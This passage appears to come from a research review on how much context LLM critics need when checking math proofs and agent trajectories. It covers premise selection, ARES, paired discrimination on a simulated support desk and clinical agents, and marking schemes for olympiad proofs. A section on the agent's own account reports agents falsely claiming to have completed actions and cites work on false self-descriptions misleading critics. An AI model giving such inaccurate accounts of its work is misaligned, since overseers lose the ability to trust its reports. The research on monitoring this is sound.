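Ling and colleagues ran an earlier test of this kind in 2023. In their format, called *Natural Program*, the model that solves the problem first numbers the facts in the question. It then writes each step with the numbers of the statements it uses, such as "#4 (by #2)". The critic checks each step against only the cited statements. The method doesn't work on ordinary solutions, which lack these citations, and the solver's citations can be wrong. In one rainfall problem, the solver correctly subtracted 0.35 inches from 0.81 but cited only the statement containing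 the 0.35, so the critic rejected the step.

The test used GPT-3.5 Turbo and six tasks, each with 50 valid solutions and 50 faulty ones. The critic received either every earlier statement or only the cited ones. A solution passed only if every step passed.

| What the critic saw | Valid solutions accepted | Faulty solutions rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier statements | 66% | 48% | 57% |
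| Cited statements only | 85% | 54% | 69% |
| Cited statements only, no worked example in the prompt | 75% | 31% | 53% |

This is better evidence that irrelevant text distracts a critic, since the first two rows differ only in context and a 12-point gap over 600 solutions is too large to be chance. But the improvement came mostly from fewer false alarms, whereas the premise method in PERL produced more of them. On problems about dates, when the uncited statements were removed, this critic accepted 90% of valid solutions, up from 26%, but rejected only 56% of faulty ones, down from 76%.

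Leaving the worked example out of the prompt lowered performance by 16 points, an even larger effect than changing the context. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also far weaker than current critics, which may be less easily distracted by irrelevant steps.

One of the six tasks served as an unintended control. The solver had to join the last letters of a list of words, and each step built on all the earlier ones, so showing only the relevant steps left out little. Accuracy was 51% with either context.

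### Leaving out wrong steps

A critic can also go wrong by trusting an earlier mistake. If it takes the 18 in the pens solution as given, it will approve step 3. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces ARES, a method that removes steps the critic has already found doubtful. In each pass through the solution, the critic takes the steps in order and estimates the probability that each one follows from the steps kept so far. A program then randomly keeps or drops the step according to that probability. After many passes, a step's score is the average of its estimated probabilities.

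Suppose the critic gives step 2 of the pens solution a probability of 0.1. The 18 is then available in only 10% of the passes when the critic reaches step 3. If the critic fully accepts step 3 when it can see where the 18 came from and rejects it otherwise, the score for step 3 is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1

Steps 2 and 3 both get a low score, so ARES catches the inherited error but doesn't distinguish it from a native one. For a solution with *m* steps, the number of passes *N* needed to estimate every score to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, is

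*N* ≥ ln(2*m*/δ) / (2ε²)

With 10 steps and ε and δ both at 0.1, this takes 265 passes. In practice, the program can reuse the critic's answers when the same set of steps comes up again, which avoids most of the calls.

You and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini with three kinds of context. The scores are F1 in its usual sense, based on precision and recall, averaged over sound and unsound steps:

| What the critic saw | Artificial logic chains | Recipes | PRMBench | DeltaBench |
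|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given facts only | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| All earlier steps | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Steps kept by ARES | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The logic chains and recipes are artificial tests with many inherited errors. You et al. deleted a rule or an ingredient, so that one step lacked support and later steps built on it. ARES helped greatly on these tests. On PRMBench and DeltaBench, which contain more natural reasoning, its advantage over full context was small. ARES scored slightly below full context on both when the critic was the small model Qwen3-4B.

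The large gains depend on counting inherited errors as errors. You et al. also separately varied the number of irrelevant statements and the length of the chain. Longer chains hurt the other methods more than irrelevant statements did, so inherited errors seem to have caused more trouble than distraction.

Removing all the earlier steps and leaving only the given facts lowered GPT-4o-mini's scores on the natural reasoning by about 0.11 compared with full context.

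### Newer critics

Nobody appears to have used reasoning models to repeat Mukherjee and colleagues' comparison. The closest test is by Barkallah and colleagues, who varied what they showed GPT-5.4 mini when it graded the steps in *Hard2Verify*.

The critic did worst when it was shown only the problem and a single step. Its precision and recall were both lower than when it was shown the whole solution, however many runs were combined. This is partly unavoidable, because *Hard2Verify* counts errors inherited from earlier steps, and a critic can't detect those in an isolated step.

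When GPT-5.4 mini was given the whole solution but graded one step per call, it was less likely to flag a step. It needed six runs per step, or about 56 calls per solution, to catch as many wrong steps as a single call that graded every step. Splitting the work into small checks therefore doesn't help by itself.

Their method of rewriting a proof as short blocks with stated premises did better than either. The critic checks each block assuming that the results the block cites are correct. With eight runs, it found about as many wrong steps as the ordinary critic and wrongly flagged 28% fewer correct ones. In one olympiad proof, an early result showed only that a set could not contain both *d* and −*d*, but a later lemma used it as if all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. With the early result stated next to the lemma, the critic detected the difference.

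Restricted context explains only part of this improvement. A single call that read the entire rewritten proof also beat the ordinary critic, so stating the premises clearly helped even without hiding any of the proof. The block checks also needed a final call that regraded the original steps in light of the reported errors. When Barkallah and colleagues had that call accept the reports without review, the method did worse than the ordinary critic.

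Later steps can also be useful context. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) scores each step twice, once from the steps before it and once from the steps after it. The scores based on earlier steps were better late in a solution, and those based on later steps were better early on. Both kinds of score were best where they drew on the most steps, which is evidence against the idea that more context generally harms a critic.

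Researchers can also narrow the critic's focus without selecting premises. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini check a whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and reject the proof if any check found an error. On 300 olympiad-level proofs, this raised the share of faulty proofs rejected from about 68% to 84%, but lowered the share of correct proofs accepted from 92% to 86%. Because any of up to seven checks could reject a proof, some of both changes would have happened without the narrower focus.

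Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that were labeled correct but that GPT-5-mini had rejected, and found that 10 contained a critical error that the annotators had missed. Only four of GPT-5-mini's objections were nonsense, compared with 18 of 20 for a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. A strong critic's apparent losses on correct solutions may therefore be partly due to labeling mistakes, but Llama 3.1 8B's losses in PERL are more likely to be real.

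## Showing the critic the whole trajectory or only the final reply

Critics of agent runs often see much less than critics of mathematical solutions. In a common setup, the critic reads only the user's request and the agent's final reply, then judges whether the agent handled the request well. This takes less computation than reading the whole trajectory, but some faults don't appear in the reply.

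Suppose one solution to the pens problem works out 15.30 correctly and another makes two errors that cancel out. A critic that sees only "The total is 15.30" receives the same text both times. Random sampling may lead it to flag one and pass the other, but the chance of a flag is the same for both. With *g* for the request and *a* for the reply:

P(flag | faulty run) = P(flag | *g*, *a*) = P(flag | clean run)

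This holds for any critic, however capable, that works only from the request and the reply, but not for one that can also look things up, for example in the agent's files.

Such a critic can still appear to detect these faults. If it flags 60% of replies of this kind, good or bad, it will also flag 60% of the faulty runs, and a test that looks only at faulty runs will report a recall of 60%. *Paired discrimination* corrects for this by comparing each faulty run with the same run without the fault:

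Δ = flag rate on faulty runs − flag rate on the same runs without the fault

In this example, Δ is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. A critic that flagged every faulty run and no clean one would score 1, and a critic that flagged every run would score 0.

### The support-desk experiment

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi measured paired discrimination on a simulated support desk for an online shop. The agent handles refund requests with seven tools, including ones that look up an order, check whether it is eligible for a refund, and pay the refund. A written procedure lists the steps the agent should follow in order, but the software doesn't enforce it, so the refund tool will pay out even if the agent never checked the order's eligibility.

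The test set has 100 clean runs, produced by a script that always follows the procedure. It also has 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six kinds of fault. A program made each faulty run by changing one thing at a known step of a clean run and then executing the altered sequence, so the tool outputs were real. Four of the six kinds of fault leave the final reply unchanged.

Qwen2.5 14B, an open model, served as two critics. One saw only the request and the final reply, and had to judge the reply. The other saw every step and had to check each one against the procedure.

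| Injected fault | Reply | Reply-only critic: recall | Reply-only critic: Δ | Step-checking critic: recall | Step-checking critic: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the refund policy | unchanged | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | unchanged | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Pays a refund without the eligibility check | unchanged | 74% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
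| Refunds the wrong amount | unchanged | 76% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stops early | changed | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | changed | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

(The values of Δ cover the 251 faulty runs whose clean originals were among the 100 that the critics graded.)

The reply-only critic's recall on the first four faults depends on which runs contained them. This critic flagged 13 of the 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund, but none of the 50 in which the agent rightly passed the case on because the order was too old, non-refundable or someone else's. The program could insert a wrong refund amount only where the shop charged a restocking fee, and the critic flagged 10 of the 17 such clean runs. The program could insert the needless lookup into any run, so the critic's recall on that fault was lower.

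Subtracting the critic's overall false-alarm rate would not have solved this. For 151 of the 200 faulty runs with an unchanged reply, the critic also graded the clean original, and it gave both runs the same verdict every time. Yet it flagged 109 of the 200 faulty runs (54.5%) and 33% of the clean runs, so subtracting would have left a difference of 21.5 points that could be mistaken for a modest ability to detect faults.

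The step-checking critic flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of the 100 clean ones. But 100 clean runs are too few to show that it would be safe to deploy, because its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, about 40% of its flags would be false alarms.

### Varying the context and the instruction separately

The two critics differed in what they saw and what they had to do. Mohammadi therefore published predictions and then tested all four combinations with the same model. This time the critics also graded the 41 clean originals that had been missing, so every fault could be compared with its original.

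| What the critic saw | Instruction | Clean runs flagged | Δ, reply unchanged | Δ, reply changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | judge the reply | 22.7% | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Request and reply | check each step | 15.6% | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| All steps | judge the reply | 0% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| All steps | check each step | 0% | 1.00 | 0.53 |

When the final reply was unchanged, the critic needed to see the steps to tell faulty runs from clean ones. (The −0.01 comes from one pair out of 200, where the software gave different verdicts on identical inputs.) When the reply changed, showing the step-checking critic the steps made no measurable difference.

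The critic's instructions also affected its score. In the third row, the critic saw every step, but it was instructed to report a fault only if the reply gave it a reason to. It flagged all 100 runs with an unchecked or wrong refund, 32 of the 50 with an invented product code, and 6 of the 50 with a needless lookup. Passing a needless lookup arguably follows the prompt, since the lookup doesn't make the reply wrong. The critic may have detected some of the faults it didn't report, so the lower score of 0.69 doesn't mean that it missed them all.

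Mohammadi ran this second experiment with the same model, prompts and temperature of zero, but with a newer version of the software that runs the model. The reply-only critic's recall on the four kinds of fault that leave the reply unchanged fell from between 34% and 76% to between 20% and 26%, with a drop of as much as 54 points for one kind. Its paired discrimination stayed at zero. The step-checking critic was much more stable, repeating its earlier verdict on 392 of 400 runs.

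### What seeing every step did not fix

Apart from the apology with a voucher, the step-checking critic missed nearly all the invented promises. In one run, the reply included a claim that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, but the trajectory showed no cancellation. The critic checked all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with 92% confidence. In 11 of its 41 misses, the critic mentioned the invented promise in its explanation and accepted it.

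Telling the critic to judge the reply while it could see every step raised Δ on these promises from 0.18 to 0.26, an increase that could be due to chance. A separate check of each claim in the reply might work better, but Mohammadi did not test one.

Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, received the same step-checking prompt and flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all 100 clean ones. Its standard F1 was 0.85, but flagging every run would have scored 0.86 because three quarters of them were faulty. It correctly identified the faulty step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged. Always naming the same step would have been right for at most a third of the faulty runs, so the model had some information about the faults that its yes-or-no verdicts didn't reflect.

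The experiment covers one simulated environment and two local models from 2024. Its faults are artificial, and two thirds of them are designed to leave the reply unchanged, a choice that strongly affects the comparison. To see which faults occur naturally, Mohammadi had Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 requests as the agent. A rule-based checker found faults in 13 runs, and all 13 had stopped early, which affects the reply.

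On these natural runs, seeing the steps gave no clear advantage. The reply-only critic flagged 11 of the 13 faulty runs and 18 of the other 47, a difference in flag rates of 0.46. The step-checking critic flagged 6 of the faulty runs and 4 of the others, a difference of 0.38. Some of the other 47 may have contained faults that the checker's rules don't cover. Seven of the faulty runs ended with a reply that reads like a resolution, and the step-checking critic passed all seven.

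### The same test on clinical agents

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) applied the paired design to agents that retrieve laboratory results and order drugs, tests and referrals using simulated patient records. Ghafouri turned 193 correct runs into 416 faulty versions, each with one error such as a tenfold overdose, the wrong patient or a skipped laboratory check. Six open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters graded whole runs. These models are newer than those in the support-desk experiment, though none is from 2026.

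These are the average results when the instruction was to check each step:

| What the critics saw | Correct runs flagged | Δ, final answer unchanged | Δ, final answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | 54% | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| … and the agent's tool calls | 39% | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| … and the record system's responses | 7% | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| … and the agent's written reasoning | 6% | 0.81 | 0.59 |

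The faults in the last column change the answer, so the entry in the first row didn't have to be zero. But many of these faults replace one plausible laboratory value with another, and a critic that can't see the record has nothing to compare the value with. Showing the critic the record system's responses therefore helped a lot, especially with misreported values, where it raised Δ by 0.64. It also cut false alarms from 39% to 7%.

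When the critics saw the same material, changing the instruction moved Δ by at most 0.10, much less than in the support-desk experiment. This is probably because even under Ghafouri's most general instruction, the critic had to judge whether the agent had completed the task correctly and safely, and was not restricted to faults visible in the reply.

Qwen3 8B reached a Δ of 0.67 with the full trajectory, so size alone doesn't explain why Llama 3.1 8B failed. Medical training didn't help. MedGemma 27B scored 0.73, compared with 0.81 for Gemma 3 27B, the general model of the same size. MedGemma was also the only critic to miss tenfold overdoses, passing four of nine.

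Misreported values remained the hardest faults to catch, even with the full trajectory. Ghafouri read 40 explanations critics gave for calling a faulty run safe. In nine of them, the critic acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record, so some of these misses were errors of judgement rather than detection.

### Results with 2026 models

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic. They altered recorded runs of a personal-assistant agent to make 637 pairs, each with a faulty and a clean version. The critic had to decide whether a run met one stated criterion, for example that a certain tool call had succeeded.

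| Critic | Faulty versions detected | Clean versions flagged | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | 51% | 68% | −0.17 |
| Reply and full transcript | 84% | 13% | 0.71 |
| Transcript and final state of the files and data, with each claim checked | 97% | 2% | 0.95 |

A reply-only critic can score below zero here because a missing verdict counts as an error on both versions. Suppose the critic receives identical input for the two versions. It reports a fault with probability *p* and gives no verdict with probability *q*. Its detection rate is then *p* and its false-alarm rate is *p* + *q*, so

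Δ = *p* − (*p* + *q*) = −*q*

The full transcript can also leave out a fault. To create one kind of fault, Sanayei and colleagues changed a stored value in the agent's environment without changing the transcript. The critic with the transcript scored −0.94 on these pairs, which suggests it gave no verdict on nearly all of them. The third critic, Sauron, could inspect the stored data and scored 0.90.

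Sauron normally searches the transcript for the parts it needs. On a separate set of 860 decisions, putting the whole transcript in its prompt raised F1 by 0.01 and tripled the cost. Irrelevant text did not make GPT-5.6 Sol less accurate here, though it seems to have made GPT-3.5 Turbo less accurate in 2023.

More evidence doesn't always help, though. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a critic that read agent transcripts missed 12 of 27 safety violations. When it also received the complete server logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms on clean runs, up from none. The benchmark now uses a fixed rule for every criterion that can be written as one and leaves the rest to the critic.

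Other tests give newer critics the whole trajectory but don't compare this with a narrower view. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) has human labels for 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs by tool-using agents, with each step labeled as correct and useful, neutral, or wrong. The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning turned on, matched 81.6% of the labels and found the first wrong step, or correctly reported none, in 65.8% of runs.

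Judging from the published breakdown, about 63% of the steps are correct, so a critic that approved every step would match about 63% of the labels. Several of the open models scored below that baseline. The two critics that Fan and colleagues examined in detail tended to approve steps, unlike the GPT-6 models that flagged most of Shen and colleagues' successful coding runs. Neutral steps were the hardest to label, partly because it may only become clear later in the run whether a search was useful.

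Research agents seem harder still to grade. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested critics on altered runs, and the best overall scores for finding faults were 45.7% in the reasoning, 54.5% in tool use and 47.5% in the final report. The critics had particular trouble telling whether the agent's evidence supported its claims.

### Relying on the agent's own account

A full trajectory includes the agent's own description of its work. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that this description can mislead critics when it is false.

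Agents also give false accounts that nobody planted. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents whose results a program could check against the shop's or airline's database. In nearly half of the failed airline and retail runs, the agent claimed it had completed an action when it had not. Five critics, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini, tried to tell these runs from real successes.

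Advani measured the critics' performance with *AUROC*, the probability that a critic rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5, and no combination of critic and prompt exceeded 0.65, even though one prompt told the critic to go through the run turn by turn, much like the instruction that worked well on the support desk's injected faults.

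Advani concludes that the critics took confident claims of completion as evidence that the agent had finished the task. That can't be the whole explanation, because the critics still did not exceed 0.65 with a prompt that removed everything the agent had written and left only the user's requests and the tool outputs. They must also have had trouble telling from the tool outputs whether the task was done.

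Leaving out the agent's reasoning did little harm where it was tested. Ghafouri's critics discriminated about as well overall without it, and their Δ on misreported values was 0.18 higher. Sauron reads what the agent wrote, but a separate model call checks each claim against the passage it cites before the claim can support a verdict. Removing that check lowered Sauron's F1 by 0.03 and its cost by about a third.

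## Giving the critic a reference solution and a marking scheme

Developers can also give a critic a *reference solution*, which is a correct solution to the same problem. For the pens problem, it would include 12 + 5 = 17, and a critic could find the error in step 2 by comparing the two solutions. Developers can also provide a *marking scheme*, which lists how many points each part of a solution earns.

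A reference solution and a marking scheme can both mislead a critic when a solution takes a different route. For example, a solver could take 10% off the pens (12 to 10.80) and off the book (5 to 4.50), then add the two to get 15.30. This is correct, but it never states that 12 + 5 is 17. If the scheme gives a point for that sum, a critic applying it literally would withhold the point.

Most of the evidence comes from olympiad proofs. Unless noted otherwise, the results in this section are marks or verdicts on whole proofs, not on individual steps.

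### Marking a proof from 0 to 7

Olympiad graders give each proof a whole number of points from 0 to 7, with partial credit for real progress. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes the marking scheme for Problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO).

The problem concerns a polynomial *P* of degree *n* with real coefficients, no repeated roots and *P*(0) ≠ 0. For some *k* smaller than *n*, every factor of *P* of degree *k* has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that *P* has a nonreal root. The reference solution in effect assumes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction:

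1. It is enough to treat the case *n* = *k* + 1, because one can keep any *k* + 1 of the roots and drop the rest.
2. Leaving out one root at a time gives *n* factors of degree *n* − 1. Each has a zero coefficient, which can't be the first or the last, so there are only *n* − 2 places for it. Two of the *n* factors must therefore have a zero in the same place. This is the *pigeonhole* step.
3. Let *Q* be what remains of *P* without either of the two roots left out. The two factors are then (*x* + *r*)*Q* and (*x* + *s*)*Q*, with *r* ≠ *s*. If *b<sub>m</sub>* is the coefficient of *x<sup>m</sup>* in *Q*, the shared zero means that *b*<sub>*m*−1</sub> + *rb<sub>m</sub>* = 0 and *b*<sub>*m*−1</sub> + *sb<sub>m</sub>* = 0. Subtracting gives (*r* − *s*)*b<sub>m</sub>* = 0, so *b<sub>m</sub>* and *b*<sub>*m*−1</sub> are both zero.
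4. A polynomial with two consecutive zero coefficients cannot have all its roots real and distinct, which is the contradiction.

The scheme consists of checkpoints, zero-credit items and deductions. The checkpoints award 1 point for the reduction in step 1 and 2 points for each of the other steps, with 1 point for a partial proof of step 4. The zero-credit items include working through specific examples and asserting the reduction without justification. Under the deductions, a minor gap, such as never using *r* ≠ *s*, loses 1 point, a flawed step 4 caps the mark at 5, and stopping after the pigeonhole step caps it at 3.

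A proof that justifies the reduction, completes the pigeonhole step and stops there earns 1 + 2 = 3 points, and the cap of 3 doesn't change its mark. If the proof only asserts the reduction, it earns 0 + 2 = 2. Caps matter more for proofs that get further. A proof that completes steps 1 to 3 and partly proves step 4 earns 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6 points from the checkpoints, but if its attempt at step 4 is flawed, the cap lowers the mark to 5.

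### Six critics with and without help

Ma and colleagues collected 435 proofs that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 145 problems from six competitions. Experts with Putnam-level or national olympiad experience marked them. Two experts independently marked 41% of the proofs, and their marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

Six critics then marked the same proofs under four conditions. The figures are mean errors, the average distance in points between the critic's mark and the experts':

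| Critic | No extra context | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every critic, and it helped much more than the reference solution did. Without either document, o3 marked proofs 0.92 points too high on average. With both, its marks were 0.01 points too low on average, and the share within a point of the experts' marks rose from about 50% to 77%.

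Most of the over-scoring was on weak proofs. Without context, o3 over-scored proofs worth 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7. Some of this is unavoidable because a proof worth 0 can't be marked too low, but that was also true when o3 had context. On proofs worth 5 to 7, context instead raised o3's marks by 0.8. Ma and colleagues conclude that a critic without context struggles to judge how much progress a proof has made.

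Over-scoring seems to be worse when the critic can't solve the problem itself. On problems where o3's own proofs earned at most 2 points, it over-scored by 1.4 points without context. It gave its own proof of one Putnam problem 7 points, calling it "essentially correct". With context, it found that a central inequality failed for some values and gave the proof 1 point. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs on which o3's marks with and without context differed most, and found that 80% combined a sophisticated presentation with a fundamental logical error.

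### When more context did not help

Five of the six critics had a lower mean error with the marking scheme alone than with both the scheme and the reference solution. The 95% intervals overlap for all five, though only barely for GPT-4o, so none of these differences is certain on its own. Two further open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 70B, showed the same tendency.

The reference solution may not be responsible. The prompt for the scheme alone told the critic to follow the scheme exactly, while the prompt for both documents told it to treat the scheme as advice and to credit other valid methods. Ma and colleagues also tried a strict prompt with both documents on three critics, which allows a fairer comparison:

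| Critic | Scheme only, strict | Both, strict | Both, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.23 | 1.27 | 1.37 |

Adding the reference solution raised the mean error by only 0.03 to 0.09 points between the two strict conditions. The small effect isn't surprising, because the marking scheme already contains the solution's main ideas. o3's best result may come more from the flexible instructions than from the reference.

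Ma and colleagues recommend flexible instructions for the strongest critics and strict ones for weaker critics, arguing that only strong models can match an unusual proof to the right checkpoints. A simpler explanation also fits. The strict prompt lowered all three critics' average marks by a similar amount, 0.30 to 0.37 points. Gemini and o4-mini had been over-scoring, so lower marks brought them closer to the experts. o3 had not been over-scoring on average, so the same shift made it too harsh. The strict prompt also made all three critics slightly worse at ranking proofs of the same problem, which suggests that it changed their strictness more than their judgement.

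Another comparison suggests that strict instructions can do more than lower every mark. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) needed a cheap critic to score proofs while training a small model. They tested five prompts with gpt-oss-20B on 438 human-marked proofs of 22 problems. Their measure ignores constant differences in strictness because it subtracts the average mark for each problem, separately for the critic and the human graders, before comparing their marks. If the graders give four proofs of a problem 1, 3, 5 and 7 points and the critic gives them 0, 2, 4 and 6, the error is 0.

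A strict version of Ma and colleagues' prompt had the lowest error, at 1.21, compared with 1.43 for the flexible version and 1.36 to 1.57 for the other three. Lowering every mark by the same amount could not produce this improvement. gpt-oss-20B may have been giving weak proofs too much credit, which bunched its marks together, and the strict prompt may have spread them out. "Strict" also means different things in different prompts, and Qu and colleagues' strict version still included instructions to credit a different but valid method.

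Adding a reference solution to the marking scheme slightly increased the error, by 0.02 to 0.08, in all three critic configurations tested. The target marks in that test came from Gemini 3 Pro, which had also written the marking schemes, so the result measures agreement with that model rather than with human markers.

### When experts and critics share a scheme

Ma and colleagues' own study has a related problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes from the reference solutions, and both the experts and the critics used them to mark the proofs. The experts' marks therefore partly depend on choices that could have been different, such as whether the pigeonhole step is worth 2 points or 3. A critic with the same scheme can match the experts on those choices without judging the mathematics any better. The experts could also see an AI-generated judgement of each proof, which may have moved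 their marks closer to a model's.

Ma and colleagues tested how much it matters that the critic uses the experts' marking schemes by giving o3 different schemes along with the reference solution. Its mean error rose from 0.96 with the experts' schemes to 1.16 with new schemes that Gemini generated from the same prompt, and to 1.20 with schemes that o3 wrote itself. There is no obvious reason why Gemini's second set of schemes should be worse than its first, so the error probably rose because o3 and the experts were no longer using the same schemes.

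This gives a rough estimate of how much of the benefit depends on sharing. Adding the original scheme to the reference solution lowered o3's error by 0.37 points. Adding a new Gemini scheme lowered it by 0.17, and adding o3's own scheme by 0.13. On these figures, half or more of the scheme's benefit came from using the same one as the experts. (The uncertainty in each mean error is about 0.12 points, so the true share could be quite different.)

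Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose. Contest graders share a scheme so that their marks agree, and a critic that assists them should have it too. But someone who has to generate a scheme for a new problem should expect an error larger than 0.96.

A better test for that case comes from Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *REFGRADER*, where the critic derives its own scheme and the human graders never see it. The critic, Gemini 2.5 Pro, works in five stages:

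1. It sorts a collection of correct solutions, taken from an online forum, into groups that use similar approaches.
2. It picks the group closest to the proof it has to mark.
3. It breaks the reference solution into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. It divides 7 points among them.
5. It looks for errors in the proof, including contradictions with the reference, and awards points by the scheme.

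The second stage should help with proofs that take an unusual route, as long as someone on the forum took it too. In a shorter version, the critic receives the closest reference solution but makes no scheme. The mean errors below are for 385 proofs of 2025 olympiad problems from MathArena, a site that publishes human marks for model-written proofs, and for 90 proofs of problems from the shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO):

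| What the critic used | MathArena | IMO shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Closest reference solution | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Closest reference solution and its own scheme (four versions) | 1.26–1.50 | 1.19–1.36 |

Without a reference solution or marking scheme, the critic's marks were less accurate than giving every proof the same average mark, which would produce an error of about 1.87 on the MathArena proofs and 1.68 on the shortlist. The critic ranked proofs better than chance, but it almost never gave fewer than 3 points, even to proofs that made no progress.

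The derived schemes cut the error on MathArena by 35% to 46%. This gain can't come from the critic using the same scheme as the graders, so it is the best evidence here that marking schemes improve a critic's judgement. Averaging repeated runs of the unaided critic didn't achieve the same gain. The most accurate schemes gave more points to the ideas that are hardest to think of, or awarded points for proving a milestone by any method. Combining the two rules worked less well than using either alone.

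### Verdicts of correct or incorrect

Marking schemes help less when the critic only has to decide whether a proof is correct. Even the unaided critic in *REFGRADER* could separate complete proofs from incomplete ones quite well, but it had trouble with partial credit.

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), an NVIDIA team led by a different Mahdavi, tested such verdicts directly in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*. They measured a critic's precision (the share of the proofs it accepted that were correct) and its recall (the share of the correct proofs that it accepted). On Ma and colleagues' proofs, where 6 or 7 points counted as correct, a marking scheme raised precision from 39% to 61% for Qwen3-30B and from 74% to 80% for gpt-oss-120B. On a second set, mostly from MathArena, Qwen3-30B's precision rose only from 23% to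 24%, and gpt-oss-120B's fell from 46% to 44%. The team concluded that the overall gain isn't significant.

Changing the general instructions had a larger effect. On the second set, Qwen3-30B's precision was 18% with a general prompt for reviewing solutions and 58% with one that required a rigorous justification for every step. With that same strict prompt, gpt-oss-120B rejected most of Ma and colleagues' correct proofs. Its recall was 26%, compared with 79% under a prompt that allowed small flaws.

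The NVIDIA team also had gpt-oss-120B judge each proof step by step and accept it only if every step passed. Precision rose from 74% to 89%, but recall fell from 79% to 36%, probably because false alarms add up over many steps.

A critic can also accept seriously flawed proofs even when it has a reference solution. GPT-5 judged 48 proofs that gpt-oss models wrote for the two hardest USAMO 2025 problems. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. It still accepted flawed proofs when given a correct solution or when a majority vote was taken over five runs. If only one proof in 50 were correct, a critic that accepted wrong proofs at the rate of seven in 48 would accept about seven wrong proofs for every correct one.

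Studies disagree on whether marks from 0 to 7 are better than verdicts for choosing the best of several proofs. Ma and colleagues tested this on 29 problems with 16 proofs each. With a reference solution, a marking scheme and the median mark from five runs, o3 picked proofs worth 4.14 points on average, compared with 2.48 when it gave only verdicts. A perfect selector would have reached 4.62. The NVIDIA team repeated the comparison with two open models and found no consistent advantage for marks, and no benefit from adding a reference solution or a marking scheme. They averaged 32 judgements per proof, which turns a yes-or-no verdict into a finer score and may explain why marks had no consistent advantage. With only 29 problems, one different choice also changes the success rate by 3.4 percentage points.

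### Proofs that resemble the scheme and proofs that do not

A marking scheme can draw a critic's attention to a proof's structure at the expense of its content. Ma and colleagues examined 50 proofs for which at least two of o3's five runs gave a mark 2 or more points from the experts'. Some of the over-scored proofs had the sections, lemmas and final condition that the scheme called for, but their central claim was false. In one, o3 rewrote a key condition so that a range of values seemed to satisfy it, though some of those values did not. Other proofs earned too much credit for elaborate techniques that didn't work, or for a broken reduction that the critic treated as a missing detail.

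o3 under-scored proofs about as often as it over-scored them. Across all five runs combined, it marked 10.8% of proofs more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 began with wrong equations, started again and found a valid proof. The experts marked the final argument, but o3 also penalized the abandoned attempt. In other cases, o3 penalized one flaw twice, by withholding the points for a checkpoint and then making a separate deduction.

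A critic may also mark down a correct proof that uses a different method. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, instructed its 48 expert graders to give full credit to any logically complete proof, even if it took a different path from the reference solution. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), a language model sometimes gave students lower marks because their approach differed greatly from the instructor's. It also penalized skipped steps that the course's conventions allowed. Graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed on the quality of 87% of solutions, while the model agreed with the graduate assistants on 67%. On one late part of a problem, which depended on earlier parts, it agreed with them only a third of the time.

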